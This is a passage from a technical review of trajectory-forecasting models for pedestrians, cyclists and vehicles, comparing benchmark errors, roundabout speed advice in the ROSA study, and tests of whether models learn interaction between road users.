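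Prutsch and Possegger's model, REM, keeps a single Transformer for all classes. It adds the outlines of walkways, crossings and drivable areas to the lane-only map used by an earlier model, EMP-M. The table gives minADE in metres over three seconds for the best of ten forecasts.

| Model | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMP-D | 0.342 | 0.724 | 1.298 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.340 | 0.746 | 0.540 |
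| PGP | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| EMP-M | 0.256 | 0.564 | 0.563 |
| REM | 0.251 | 0.564 | 0.407 |

The new map reduced the error by 28% for vehicles and 2% for pedestrians but did not reduce it for cyclists, even though walkways and crossings were added because pedestrians and cyclists do not keep to lanes. Cyclists were the hardest class to predict by miss rate as well. The benchmark counts a miss when none of the ten forecasts stays within half a metre of the true path, and the five models missed between 78% and 98% of cyclists.

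EMP-D is more accurate than EMP-M on Argoverse 2, but it came last in Delft. Prutsch and Possegger attribute this to its size, since larger models need more training data. When they trained the models to produce five forecasts instead of ten, EMP-D overtook Forecast-MAE. The ranking also changes when only the most probable of the ten forecasts is scored. REM's average error is then 0.95 metres, against 0.71 for EMP-M and 0.89 for PGP, so REM's advantage would not help a system that uses a single forecast.

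The study did not test PGP-EDG. If both teams measured the same errors for the original PGP, PGP-EDG's reductions of 22.2% and 20.0% would bring its errors to about 0.21 metres for pedestrians and 0.42 metres for cyclists, both lower than REM's. However, PGP-EDG had additional training data. The official test set also has only 454 scenarios. If it has the same class shares as the whole dataset, only about 85 of them would have a cyclist to forecast, so a few unusual riders could noticeably change the result.

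### Which class is hardest to forecast

Accuracy for each class depends on the recordings. The next table includes results for the SCOUT model, which Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo (2021) tested on inD and on ApolloScape, which was recorded from vehicles in Beijing's rush hour. It also repeats the jointly trained Scene Transformer's whole-scene errors on Waymo's interacting pairs. All figures are average errors in metres, and only those in the same row are comparable.

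| Recordings and model | Test | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft, REM | Best of 10, 3 s | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ApolloScape, SCOUT | One forecast, 3 s | 0.73 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| inD, SCOUT | One forecast, 4.8 s | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Waymo pairs, Scene Transformer | Best of 6 scenes, 8 s | 1.38 | 1.95 | 1.76 |

The Waymo figures are from 2021, so they show differences between classes rather than what current models can do.

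Pedestrians have the lowest error in three of the four rows, mainly because they are slow. They are harder to predict than cyclists when error is measured relative to distance travelled or as a shift in arrival time. At 1.4 m/s, a pedestrian covers about 4 metres in three seconds, so REM's error of 0.25 metres is about 6% of the distance walked. A cyclist at 5 m/s covers 15 metres, and REM's error of 0.56 metres is under 4% of that. These errors shift the predicted arrival at a crossing by 0.18 seconds for the pedestrian and 0.11 seconds for the cyclist.

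Vehicles have the lowest error on inD, possibly because many are parked or waiting. Carrasco and colleagues found parked cars among the road users in SCOUT's scenes, and a model can forecast a parked car almost perfectly. The Delft benchmark excludes parked vehicles and riderless bicycles as targets.

ApolloScape corrects for speed by weighting the classes. Pedestrians count for 58% of the overall score, cyclists for 22% and vehicles for 20%, regardless of how many of each there are. SCOUT's weighted error is 0.58 × 0.73 + 0.22 × 1.82 + 0.20 × 2.21 = 1.27 metres, or 1.26 using the unrounded class errors. A similar weighting on Argoverse 2 would stop good results for vehicles from hiding poor results for the other classes.

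A model that does well on Argoverse 2 as a whole may not forecast pedestrians well. *Snapshot* compared several models on the dataset's pedestrian samples, scoring only each model's most probable forecast over six seconds. The average error was 0.793 metres for a constant-velocity model and 0.693 metres for QCNet, a leading general model. The paper's own small model, built for pedestrians, reached 0.567 metres using a fifth as much observed past motion as QCNet. QCNet is designed to produce several forecasts, so scoring only one puts it at a disadvantage.

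### How much the other road users improve accuracy

These average errors depend little on whether a model receives information about other road users. Removing all surrounding road users from Snapshot's input raised its average error for pedestrians by only 3%, from 0.565 to 0.583 metres, while removing the map raised it by 15%. In *GSGFormer*, Luo, Robin and Vasishta (2023) added the parts of their pedestrian model one at a time and tested each version on inD. Adding the component for neighbouring road users left the average error at 0.31 metres and lowered the final error from 0.57 to 0.56 metres.

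Accounting for interaction between road users made more difference in an earlier test on mixed campus traffic. The model in *AMENet* (2020) places each neighbour's position, speed and direction on a grid around the road user whose path is being predicted. Including this information reduced the average error by 9.5%. A simpler grid that recorded only whether each cell was occupied increased the error by 10%, so adding information about neighbours does not always improve predictions.

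A small reduction in average error may come from a large reduction in the few encounters where interaction matters, or it may mean that the model has learned little about interaction.

### Recordings from above

The best-known overhead recordings cover different kinds of places. inD covers intersections, and the related rounD dataset has six hours of traffic at German roundabouts. INTERACTION is an international collection of driving scenes, including roundabouts. openDD covers only roundabouts and records 30 positions a second, but it has few pedestrians and cyclists. In the test data that Schlamp and colleagues took from one openDD roundabout, the crossings were occupied in only 1.3% of checks.

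The Stanford campus recordings are closer to a designed shared space, with pedestrians, skateboarders, cyclists, cars and buses. They are part of Trajnet, a benchmark whose sites *AMENet* describes as mostly pedestrian-friendly, unlike the vehicle-dominated intersections in inD. Trajnet does not supply class labels, so its scores cannot show whether a model predicts cyclists less accurately than pedestrians.

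AMENet led the Trajnet ranking in June 2020 with an average error of 0.356 metres. A Transformer that ignored all other road users had the same average error and a final error only 1.4 centimetres higher. A rule-based model, in which people repel and attract one another like particles, had an average error of 0.371 metres. Neural networks designed to represent interaction therefore had almost no advantage on this measure.

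The differences were larger on inD. DCENet, the model in *Exploring Dynamic Context for Multi-path Trajectory Prediction* (2020), uses attention to represent how neighbours' influence changes over time. SCOUT connects road users within 20 metres of one another and penalises overlapping forecasts during training. Carrasco and colleagues compared the models' predictions for the next 4.8 seconds, given 3.2 seconds of history. The table gives average errors in metres.

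| Model | Site A | Site B | Site C | Site D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 2.29 | 1.28 | 1.78 | 2.17 | 1.88 |
| AMENet | 1.07 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| DCENet | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| SCOUT | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much accuracy varies between intersections. SCOUT had the lowest mean error but came third at site D.

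The models had also trained on other recordings from the same four sites. Carrasco and colleagues considered it fairer to exclude one site from training. When they excluded site D, SCOUT's error there rose from 0.40 to 0.56 metres. They describe this as still better than all the earlier models, but that is true only when it is compared with those models' mean errors over the four sites. At site D, DCENet's error was half as large, although DCENet had trained on traffic from that site.

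### Roundabouts and intersections

Forecasting is harder at a roundabout partly because vehicles keep turning. For a car travelling at 25 km/h round a circle with a radius of 15 metres, a constant-velocity forecast is 1.6 metres off after one second and 13.7 metres off after three. A model can learn the curve, but it also has to predict which exit the driver will take.

Carrasco and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training and testing SCOUT on both intersections and roundabouts. They appear to have used a 3.2-second horizon for these tests, which is shorter than the one used for the table above.

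| Training data | Average / final error at inD intersections | Average / final error at rounD roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of site | 0.33 / 0.52 m | 1.22 / 2.55 m |
| Other kind of site | 0.54 / 1.02 m | 1.38 / 3.45 m |

When the training and test data came from the same kind of site, the average error was 3.7 times as high at roundabouts. The researchers attribute this to the layout, higher speeds and frequent interactions, but rounD also had only half as many training sequences. A dataset with more moving vehicles will also have higher errors in metres, even if its traffic is no less predictable.

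Accuracy also varied with the size of the roundabout. The model trained on intersections did better than the one trained on roundabouts at smaller roundabouts, where paths were straighter, but worse at larger ones. An average across roundabouts is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform at a particular one.

The difference is smaller in the campus recordings. AMENet's average error was 0.66 and 0.80 metres at two roundabouts and 0.54 metres at an intersection. It was 0.23 metres in a corridor where 31% of paths were non-linear, but 0.56 metres in another where 88% were. The shape of the paths may therefore matter more than the type of site. For near-linear paths, AMENet and the variants tested with it all had average errors of 0.2 metres or less.

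Schlamp and colleagues conclude from SCOUT and one other study that models covering both vehicles and vulnerable road users tend to do worse at roundabouts than at intersections. The evidence suggests this is true, but there is little of it, and none of the results above separates pedestrians and cyclists from vehicles at roundabouts.

### Why scores from different datasets cannot be ranked

Schlamp and colleagues tabulate the average and final errors of 13 earlier models and label the values as metres. The tests behind such figures can differ a lot, as four of the entries show.

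| Model | Listed errors | What the figures are |
|---|---|---|
| GSGFormer | 10.27 / 16.67 | Pixels, best of 20 forecasts, pedestrians on a campus |
| AMENet | 0.73 / 1.59 | Metres, most likely forecast, all classes at inD intersections |
| DCENet | 0.52 / 1.23 | Lower than the 0.69 / 1.52 metres that Carrasco and colleagues report for inD |
| SCOUT | 1.38 / 3.45 | Metres, training at intersections and testing at roundabouts |

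Luo and colleagues state that their GSGFormer results on the Stanford data are in pixels, which is the only reason the model looks like the worst in the table. The figures would make little sense in metres, because a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers only 6.7 metres in the 4.8-second horizon. The model's errors were 0.30 and 0.55 metres on inD, and 0.29 and 0.50 metres on the ETH/UCY pedestrian recordings.

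It is unclear why DCENet has two scores. One may be for the most likely forecast and the other for the best of several. For AMENet, scoring the best of ten forecasts lowers the average error on inD from 0.73 to 0.64 metres.

SCOUT's entry comes from the harder of its two roundabout tests, in which the model had never trained on a roundabout. With roundabout training, its errors were 1.22 and 2.55 metres. Schlamp and colleagues compare the higher figures with their own model's average error of 1.29 metres over five seconds. They tested their model at a different site, the one roundabout where they had trained it. Their table gives SCOUT's horizon as 4.8 seconds, but Carrasco and colleagues describe the harder test as predicting eight steps of 0.4 seconds, or 3.2 seconds.

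Horizons in the full table range from one to five seconds. Error usually grows faster than the horizon, so dividing error by horizon would not make the models comparable.

The sampling rate also affects the average error. If a forecast's error grows steadily by 0.4 metres a second, its final error after five seconds is 2 metres at any sampling rate. Measured once a second, the errors are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 metres, which average 1.20 metres. Measured ten times a second, they average 1.02 metres, because the average includes more of the small early errors.

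The share of stationary road users can have a larger effect on average error. If a model's error in both of two datasets is 0.05 metres for people standing still and 1 metre for people moving, its average error is 0.53 metres in the dataset where half the people are stationary and 0.91 metres in the one where a tenth are.

Even scores from the same dataset may not be comparable. Luo and colleagues tested GSGFormer on whole inD sites kept out of training and scored only pedestrians, using the best of 20 forecasts. Carrasco and colleagues tested SCOUT on sites that were also in its training data and scored one forecast for every class. GSGFormer's average error for pedestrians was 0.30 metres and SCOUT's was 0.52, but these tests cannot show which model is better, because the familiar sites favoured SCOUT and taking the best of 20 forecasts favoured GSGFormer.

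The same forecasts can also give different averages. SCOUT's mean error on inD is 0.46 metres if each site counts equally. Carrasco and colleagues also report 0.43 metres, probably by counting each road user equally.

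## A roundabout study from forecast to speed advice

The same change to a model can lower its distance error, improve one kind of decision and make another worse. ROSA, the roundabout system that Schlamp and colleagues published in February 2026, is a useful example because they scored its forecasts in three ways. They measured distance error, checked whether the forecasts correctly showed that a crossing or entry would be occupied, and counted how often a simulated car stopped when it followed speed advice based on the forecasts.

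### The recordings and the model

The traffic data come from openDD, which contains drone recordings of seven roundabouts in Germany. The researchers used only the roundabout rdb1, which they chose for its priority crossings. *openDD* (Breuer, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2020) lists 18.8 hours of video and 32,873 tracks for this site. Only 963 of the tracks belong to pedestrians and 831 to cyclists, about 5.5% of the total. Pedestrians and cyclists make up about 13% of the recorded time, because pedestrians stay in view for about a minute, compared with 18 seconds for a car.

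Schlamp and colleagues trained on 80% of the data, tested on 10%, and used the remaining 10% for checks during development. The model is the masked, step-by-step Transformer described earlier, and it uses three seconds of history to predict the next five seconds. It predicts only one path for each road user because the researchers wanted a definite basis for speed advice.

They trained three versions with different inputs. The table gives the error in metres at each second, and the last column gives the average over all five.

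| Input | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s (FDE) | ADE over 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and class | 0.70 | 2.37 | 4.55 | 7.28 | 10.51 | 5.08 |
| Also speed, acceleration and heading | 0.14 | 0.46 | 1.01 | 1.84 | 2.99 | 1.29 |
| Also the intended exit | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.59 | 2.36 | 1.10 |

Adding speed, acceleration and heading as inputs cut the average error by 75%. This is a surprisingly large reduction, since a network can estimate speed and heading from successive positions. One likely reason is that positions a second apart give only a rough estimate when a car is braking and turning. Another is that the version with these inputs also learns to forecast speed, acceleration and heading, and uses those forecasts in its next step.

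The researchers did not test a constant-velocity model, so it is unclear how accurate a simple calculation from the same speed and heading would have been. It would probably have done badly. *MTP-GO* (2023) reports an average error of 6.49 metres and a final error of 17.1 metres for a constant-velocity model on rounD, the other set of German roundabout recordings. Those errors come from different roundabouts, however, so they cannot replace the missing baseline.

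### What the intended exit adds

Knowing which exit a car would take made no difference to the prediction error in the first two seconds, but lowered it by 5% at three seconds, 14% at four and 21% at five. Cars at this roundabout average 6 m/s, so they travel about 12 metres in two seconds, and many have not yet reached the point where the paths of leaving and staying cars separate.

The researchers took each vehicle's exit from the end of its recorded track, so the model had correct information about the future. In practice, some cars would not transmit their route, and some drivers would miss their exit or change their minds, so 1.10 metres is a best case. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026) describes a more ambitious arrangement in which vehicles broadcast their planned paths, so others no longer have to predict them. Neither arrangement covers pedestrians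 or cyclists, who all have the same placeholder in ROSA's exit field.

### Whether the way will be clear

A driver waiting to enter needs to know whether a circulating car will be in front of the entry, not its position to the nearest metre. The researchers therefore marked out three zones on crossings and three at entries. For each second of the forecast, they used the predicted positions to determine whether each zone would be occupied and compared the result with the recording. This gave 19,944 checks for the crossings and 19,944 for the entries at each second of the forecast.

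Precision is the share of "occupied" forecasts that were correct, and low precision means needless slowing. Recall is the share of occupied cases that the model forecast, so the model misses more conflicts when recall is low.

| Zone and measure | Exit | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings, recall | Unknown | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Crossings, recall | Known | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
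| Crossings, precision | Unknown | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Crossings, precision | Known | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Entries, recall | Unknown | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Entries, recall | Known | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Entries, precision | Unknown | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Entries, precision | Known | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

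At five seconds, adding exits raised recall of occupied entries from 0.47 to 0.75, although it reduced the average distance error by only 15%. A car near an exit will either leave or pass in front of the next entry. Predicting the wrong one may add only a few metres of error, but it can make an occupied entry appear free or a free one appear occupied.

At the crossings, adding exit information made the forecasts slightly worse. Recall at five seconds fell from 0.71 to 0.64 and was also a little lower at every shorter horizon. Exit information doesn't directly indicate where pedestrians or cyclists are going, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. Training the network to use it may have made the forecasts for them less accurate. The drop may also be due to chance, because the paper reports no repeated training runs and the test contains few people on crossings.

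Crossings were occupied in 1.3% of the 19,944 checks, or about 259 cases, so the fall in recall amounts to roughly 18 more missed cases. These cases are probably not independent. The checks cover 6,648 moments at three zones, and a tenth of 18.8 hours is 6,768 seconds, which suggests that the moments are mostly a second apart. Someone who spends four seconds on a crossing would then count as four cases, so the 259 cases could represent about 65 trips across. A handful of unusual pedestrians could therefore account for the fall in recall.

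Overall accuracy would hide all of this, because a model that always forecast empty crossings would be right 98.7% of the time yet miss every occupied crossing. Adding up the errors at crossings and entries would also mislead. At five seconds, information about the exits reduced the number of missed occupied entries from about 1,226 to 578 but raised the number of missed occupied crossings from about 75 to 93. The total falls from about 1,301 to 671, but the 18 additional misses at crossings all involve people unprotected by a vehicle body.

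Zhu, Khan and Cremers (2023), in *Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction at Intersections using State and Intention Information*, also found that a model with a lower distance error can predict more collisions. At a German intersection, a model that used past paths had an average error of 3.80 metres, while one that used each vehicle's current state and intended direction had an error of 1.11 metres. But the rate of collisions between predicted paths was 0.043 for the first model and 0.101 for the second. The two models had different architectures, so the intended direction may not be the cause. Penalising predicted collisions in training lowered the second model's rate to 0.075 with almost no change in distance error.

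### The speed rule

ROSA turns the occupancy forecasts into advice with a few lines of arithmetic, which it repeats every second as a car approaches:

1. Divide the distance to the crossing by the car's speed to get its arrival time. If this is more than five seconds, give no advice yet.
2. Check whether the forecast shows anyone on the crossing at that time. If not, keep the present speed. If so, calculate a lower speed that delays the arrival by one second.
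3. Once the entry, about 8 metres further on, is also within five seconds, make the same check there and lower the speed again if necessary.

The advised speed is

v_new = 2d/t − v,

where d is the distance, t the delayed arrival time and v the present speed. This follows from steady braking, since the average speed on the way is (v + v_new)/2 and the distance is that average multiplied by t.

Suppose a car is 46 metres from the crossing and travelling at 9.2 m/s (33 km/h). It would arrive in five seconds, and the forecast shows a pedestrian there at that moment. To arrive in six seconds instead, the car should slow to 2 × 46/6 − 9.2 = 6.1 m/s (22 km/h), which takes gentle braking of about 0.5 m/s².

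A car that would arrive in T seconds at its present speed v must brake at 2v/(T + 1)². At 9.2 m/s, this is 1.2 m/s² with three seconds' warning, 2.0 with two and 4.6 with one. ROSA limits braking to 2 m/s², so a car at this speed needs at least two seconds' warning to follow the advice. A slower car needs less. The near-perfect forecasts for one second ahead are therefore of limited use for speed advice, and the system depends on the less accurate forecasts for three to five seconds ahead.

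The rule does not check whether the crossing will be free at the new arrival time. Someone walking across may still be on it a second later, and the next update then has to slow the car again. The rule never advises a driver to speed up to catch a gap. Schlamp and colleagues criticise earlier systems for giving such advice, because it can make people at the crossing feel less safe.

### The simulated approaches

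To test the advice, the researchers simulated about 6,600 approaches by a single automated car that followed every instruction. Recorded traffic from the test data determined when the crossing and the entry were occupied. The car started 250 metres away and began slowing from 50 km/h about 100 metres before the entry. Advice could start about 46 metres before the crossing.

The crossing, the entry or both were occupied in about 16% of approaches. The table shows how the advice changed those trips. In the perfect-foresight case, the system used the recorded future instead of a forecast.

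| Change in approaches with a conflict | Exit unknown | Exit known | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | −58% | −63% | −93% |
| Waiting time | −61% | −66% | −95% |
| Travel time | −3% | −3% | −5% |
| Fuel use, petrol car | −4% | −5% | −8% |
| Energy use, electric car | −9% | −10% | −17% |

Forecasting errors account for the gap between 63% and 93%, and the researchers attribute most of them to conflicts that the model missed. Even with perfect foresight, 7% of stops remained. In the other 84% of approaches, false alarms increased stops by about 1%.

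If vehicles without advice stop once on every approach with a conflict, these percentages imply 160 stops per 1,000 approaches. Without exit information, ROSA would prevent about 93 of those stops but add about 11 on clear approaches. With exit information, it would prevent about 101 and add about 7.

So although knowing the exits greatly improved recall at entries, it prevented only a few more stops. The most likely reason is that ROSA repeats its forecast every second. A conflict missed five seconds ahead is often detected three or four seconds ahead, while there is still time to slow down, and at two seconds the versions are almost equally accurate. The score for a single forecast does not include these later chances to detect the conflict.

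The paper does not separate stops for people on crossings from stops for circulating cars. Entries were occupied in 11.6% of checks, nine times as often as crossings, so most of the prevented stops were probably for cars. The overall figure could easily mask the lower recall at crossings.

### Using the forecast's uncertainty

ROSA treats each forecast path as certain. If a car has a 40% chance of passing in front of the entry and a 60% chance of leaving the roundabout, ROSA gives the same advice as it would for an entry that will almost certainly be clear.

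In *ROSA-RL*, Schlamp, Gerner and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in June at one entry of the same roundabout. Their new model forecasts a score for whether the entry will be occupied, without first predicting paths. Scores above 0.5 count as occupied, and scores further from 0.5 are treated as more confident. In some tests, they also replaced the speed rule with a policy learned by trial and error in simulation. The table gives the reduction in stops over 100 approaches with a conflict.

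| Basis for the advice | Fixed speed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast paths | 60% | not tested |
| Forecast occupancy, yes or no | 42% | 52% |
| Forecast occupancy with confidence | not tested | 80% |
| Recorded future | 78% | 80% |

The comparison between 52% and 80% is the most informative because the two policies used the same forecasts and learning method, and only the confidence information differed. With that information, the policy prevented as many stops as the one that received the recorded future. The first column shows that forecasts with similar summary scores can differ in how many stops they prevent. At five seconds, the path and occupancy forecasts had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.59 and 0.58, but one prevented 60% of stops and the other 42%.

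Despite the improvement, the policy with confidence information lengthened travel time by 7.5% on approaches without a conflict, compared with 2.5% for the policy without it. This suggests that the policy with confidence information slowed the car as a precaution. Training also penalised stopping heavily, so the policy was trained almost directly to keep the number of stops low. The test covered only an entry, so it does not show whether confidence information would help at a crossing.

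### Interaction, road-user classes and the single site

Schlamp and colleagues call ROSA's forecasts interaction-aware, but all three versions include the other road users, so comparing them doesn't show how much that information helps. The low errors could come mainly from each road user's own speed and heading and from patterns the model learned at that site. Breuer and colleagues had proposed measuring how much information about others' movement improves prediction as one of the research challenges for openDD.

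*MTP-GO* reports such a test on rounD, with ten training runs for each version. Removing all links between road users raised the average error from 0.99 to 1.13 metres and the final error from 3.10 to 3.64 metres. Removing them only from the part of the model that processes past movement made no difference. The benefit came from exchanging information while the model generated its forecast, which ROSA also does at every step. Zhu and colleagues found that sharing information between vehicles lowered the average error by 17% at one intersection and 10% at another, and *Towards Human-Like Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists its interaction component as one of the two most important on data that include rounD. Interaction modelling plausibly helps ROSA too, but the size of the effect is unknown, especially between cars and pedestrians.

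ROSA's distance errors are also averages over all classes, so they mostly reflect vehicles. The crossing results partly make up for this, but they combine pedestrians with cyclists, who approach crossings at this site more than three times as fast as pedestrians do.

Results from a single roundabout do not support the paper's statement that the method generalises to other layouts. The researchers qualify that statement by calling for more data with enough pedestrians and cyclists. They could have tested it with the same dataset, since Breuer and colleagues set aside all recordings of one of the seven roundabouts for testing on an unfamiliar site.

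### Stops as a measure of safety

The people in the recordings never met the simulated car, so they could not react to it. A real pedestrian who sees a car slowing early may decide to cross and then be on the crossing when the car arrives at its advised speed. The simulation also had no driver following the automated car, and no human driver who acted on the advice late or not at all.

Schlamp and colleagues use the fall in stops as an indirect measure of safety, reasoning that a car that does not have to stop has avoided a conflict. But stopping for a pedestrian is often the safe thing to do, and this measure ranks it below rolling over the crossing half a second behind someone. Post-encroachment time would distinguish such a close pass from one with a comfortable gap, and the researchers could have approximated it from when the road users and the car occupied each zone.

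The other difficulty is that the forecast misses 29% to 36% of occupied crossings five seconds ahead. In the results, these misses appear as stops that the advice failed to prevent, not as collisions, which implies that the simulated car still gave way when it found the crossing occupied. ROSA was in effect tested as an addition to a car that already brakes for people, and the study does not estimate what would happen if a vehicle relied on the forecast alone.

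A more direct check would need recordings of crashes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes such data from a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors track every vehicle. The records include videos, police reports and the paths of the vehicles that crashed. Researchers could use data like these to test whether a model would have forecast the conflict before a crash, and whether slower approach speeds would have left time to avoid it.

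## Controlled tests of whether models predict interaction

A model can receive the movements of everyone in a scene and still forecast each road user almost entirely from that road user's own past movements. Neither a low distance error nor a high attention weight rules this out. Researchers therefore run controlled tests, changing one thing and observing how the forecasts change. They remove the neighbours, estimate how much each input contributed to a forecast, or alter road users that should not affect it. They also check whether a model correctly forecasts which road user goes first.

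### Removing the neighbours

Researchers can remove neighbours in two ways. They can train one version of a model with information about neighbours and another without it, to see whether the information improves forecasts. They can also delete neighbours from the input of a trained model, to see whether that model uses them. Deletion can mislead, since a model trained on busy scenes may do badly in an empty one simply because it has seen few of them.

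A constant-velocity model ignores neighbours, so it is a useful baseline. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested one on the ETH/UCY pedestrian recordings with a horizon of 4.8 seconds. Its average error was 0.39 metres, against 0.44 and 0.45 metres for RED and SR-LSTM, two leading neural networks of the time. Some networks are scored on the best of 20 forecasts, so the researchers also tested a version that varied the walking direction at random. Its error was 0.28 metres, against 0.32 for Social GAN, the best of these networks, although Social GAN did better in three of the five scenes. Neural networks such as AgentFormer have since had lower errors than this baseline on the same recordings.

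Some of the networks' errors were unrelated to interaction. In one scene, most people walked at right angles to the main direction in the other four, so networks trained on those four were biased towards the wrong direction. Schöller and colleagues corrected for this by using relative movements and rotating the training paths, which cut a simple network's average error from 0.74 to 0.42 metres. They then gave the corrected networks different information about each pedestrian's 12 nearest neighbours. The table gives average errors in metres.

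| Information about neighbours | Simple network | RED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Past positions | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| True future positions | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Even the neighbours' true future positions did not improve the networks' predictions. The researchers concluded that interactions between pedestrians are either too complex to predict or too weak to affect the average. But the networks received the positions as a plain list, and a network designed to represent interaction might have used this information better. The researchers also thought that interactions involving vehicles might be more predictable, because roads constrain how vehicles move.

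Bhattacharyya, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021), in *Euro-PVI*, studied interactions between a car and the pedestrians and cyclists around it. They drove through Brussels and Leuven at busy times, and a co-pilot noted each time the car or another road user changed speed or direction because of the other. Most of the pedestrians and cyclists came within about 8 metres of the car, whereas most in nuScenes stayed more than about 20 metres away. They then compared four models with and without information about the car, leaving the links among pedestrians and cyclists in place. The table gives the final error in metres after three seconds, for the best of 20 forecasts.

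| Model | nuScenes, without car | nuScenes, with car | Euro-PVI, without car | Euro-PVI, with car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Sophie | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Joint-β-cVAE | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The difference on Euro-PVI, which the paper calls "pronounced", is only one or two centimetres, or 2% to 4%, even though the dataset was collected specifically for its interactions. All four models improved, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

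Scoring only the best of 20 forecasts probably understates the benefit of giving a model information about the car. If some forecasts have a pedestrian stopping and others have the pedestrian walking on, one of them will be close to the truth with or without that information. The information should mainly change the probability of each outcome, which likelihood measures. On Euro-PVI, the models' likelihood scores at three seconds improved by 0.03 to 0.13, and an improvement of 0.13 means about 14% more probability density on the actual path. However, Trajectron++ improved by 0.08 on both Euro-PVI and nuScenes, which does not fit the researchers' explanation that nuScenes contains too little interaction for the car to matter.

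In *Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction for Urban Driving*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, Mészáros (2026) made a similar comparison with a newer model. Like *FJMP*, the model forecasts each road user after those who influence them. One version has no links between road users and treats their futures as independent. Another links two road users if their paths cross, with the first to arrive at the crossing point influencing the other. A third also links road users whose paths would have crossed if neither had held back, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and the passing cars. In a fourth, the network infers the links itself.

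The table gives JADE in metres for the best of six forecasts, averaged over five training runs. The rounD scenes all involve a vehicle entering a roundabout, and the model was tested on a site it had not trained on.

| Recordings | No links | Paths cross | Paths would have crossed | Network finds links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.18 | 4.48 |
| INTERACTION | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
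| nuScenes | 4.43 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 5.48 |
| rounD, site 0 | 6.33 | 5.89 | 5.67 | 7.23 |
| rounD, site 1 | 3.59 | 3.48 | 3.54 | 4.30 |
| rounD, site 2 | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.56 | 3.44 |

The largest improvement over the version without links was 10%, at the roundabout with the least training data. On INTERACTION and at one of the roundabouts, the version without links had the lowest error. It also had the best likelihood at two of the three roundabouts, even though a driver looking for a gap has to respond to other traffic. Reversing the direction of every link made little difference, so the model apparently gained little from information about who influenced whom.

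Information about interaction may still be useful at roundabouts. *FJMP*, which also uses links, had lower errors than every version of Mészáros's model at sites 0 and 1, and removing the links from *MTP-GO* made it less accurate on rounD. The benefit evidently depends on how a model uses the links. Mészáros also notes that the study applied the same rules to all classes of road user and left out traffic rules, which can explain why someone waits.

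### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Removing one neighbour at a time can miss an influence that two people share. Suppose a car stops for two pedestrians and would have stopped for either one alone. If a model's input includes neither pedestrian, it predicts that the car will drive on and is wrong by 10 metres. If the input includes one or both, the error is 1 metre. Removing just one pedestrian therefore leaves the error at 1 metre, which would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

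Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff, avoid this problem. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [error(S) − error(S ∪ {i})] / (n · C(n − 1, |S|)),

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of the other inputs, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. In the example, adding a pedestrian to an empty scene cuts the error by 9 metres, and adding one to a scene that already has the other cuts it by nothing. Each pedestrian therefore gets a credit of 4.5 metres.

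Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, applied this method to several models, including Trajectron++. They measured the contribution of a road user's own past by comparing that past with standing still, and the contribution of a neighbour by cutting the link to that neighbour. For each forecast they kept only the most influential neighbour, since most people in a scene have no effect. As a control, they inserted a randomly chosen road user from another time or scene, who could not have influenced anyone.

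On ETH/UCY, the Stanford campus recordings and nuScenes, nearly all the credit went to the road user's own past movement. The most influential real neighbour got almost none, about the same as the random one. Removing all the neighbours left Trajectron++'s average error unchanged at 0.49 metres on nuScenes and raised it only from 0.30 to 0.31 metres on ETH/UCY.

The same type of model behaved differently when the researchers trained it on recordings of professional basketball, in which ten players constantly react to one another and to the ball. Deleting the other players raised its average error by 36%, or by 57% in a variant with a separate link to each neighbour. These networks can therefore learn interaction when the training data contain enough of it.

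A model may give neighbours a credit near zero because it failed to learn their influence, so the result does not prove that they have none. Makansi and colleagues point out that if researchers already know the influence exists, a credit near zero reveals that failure. Their results for mixed traffic are averages over all classes, so a larger effect for cyclists could have gone unnoticed.

Tests may also understate the influence of neighbours because a road user's past movement can already reflect it. A driver who has decided to give way to a cyclist is usually already slowing down when the forecast begins, so information about the cyclist adds little, even though the cyclist is the reason for the braking.

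### Altering road users that should not matter

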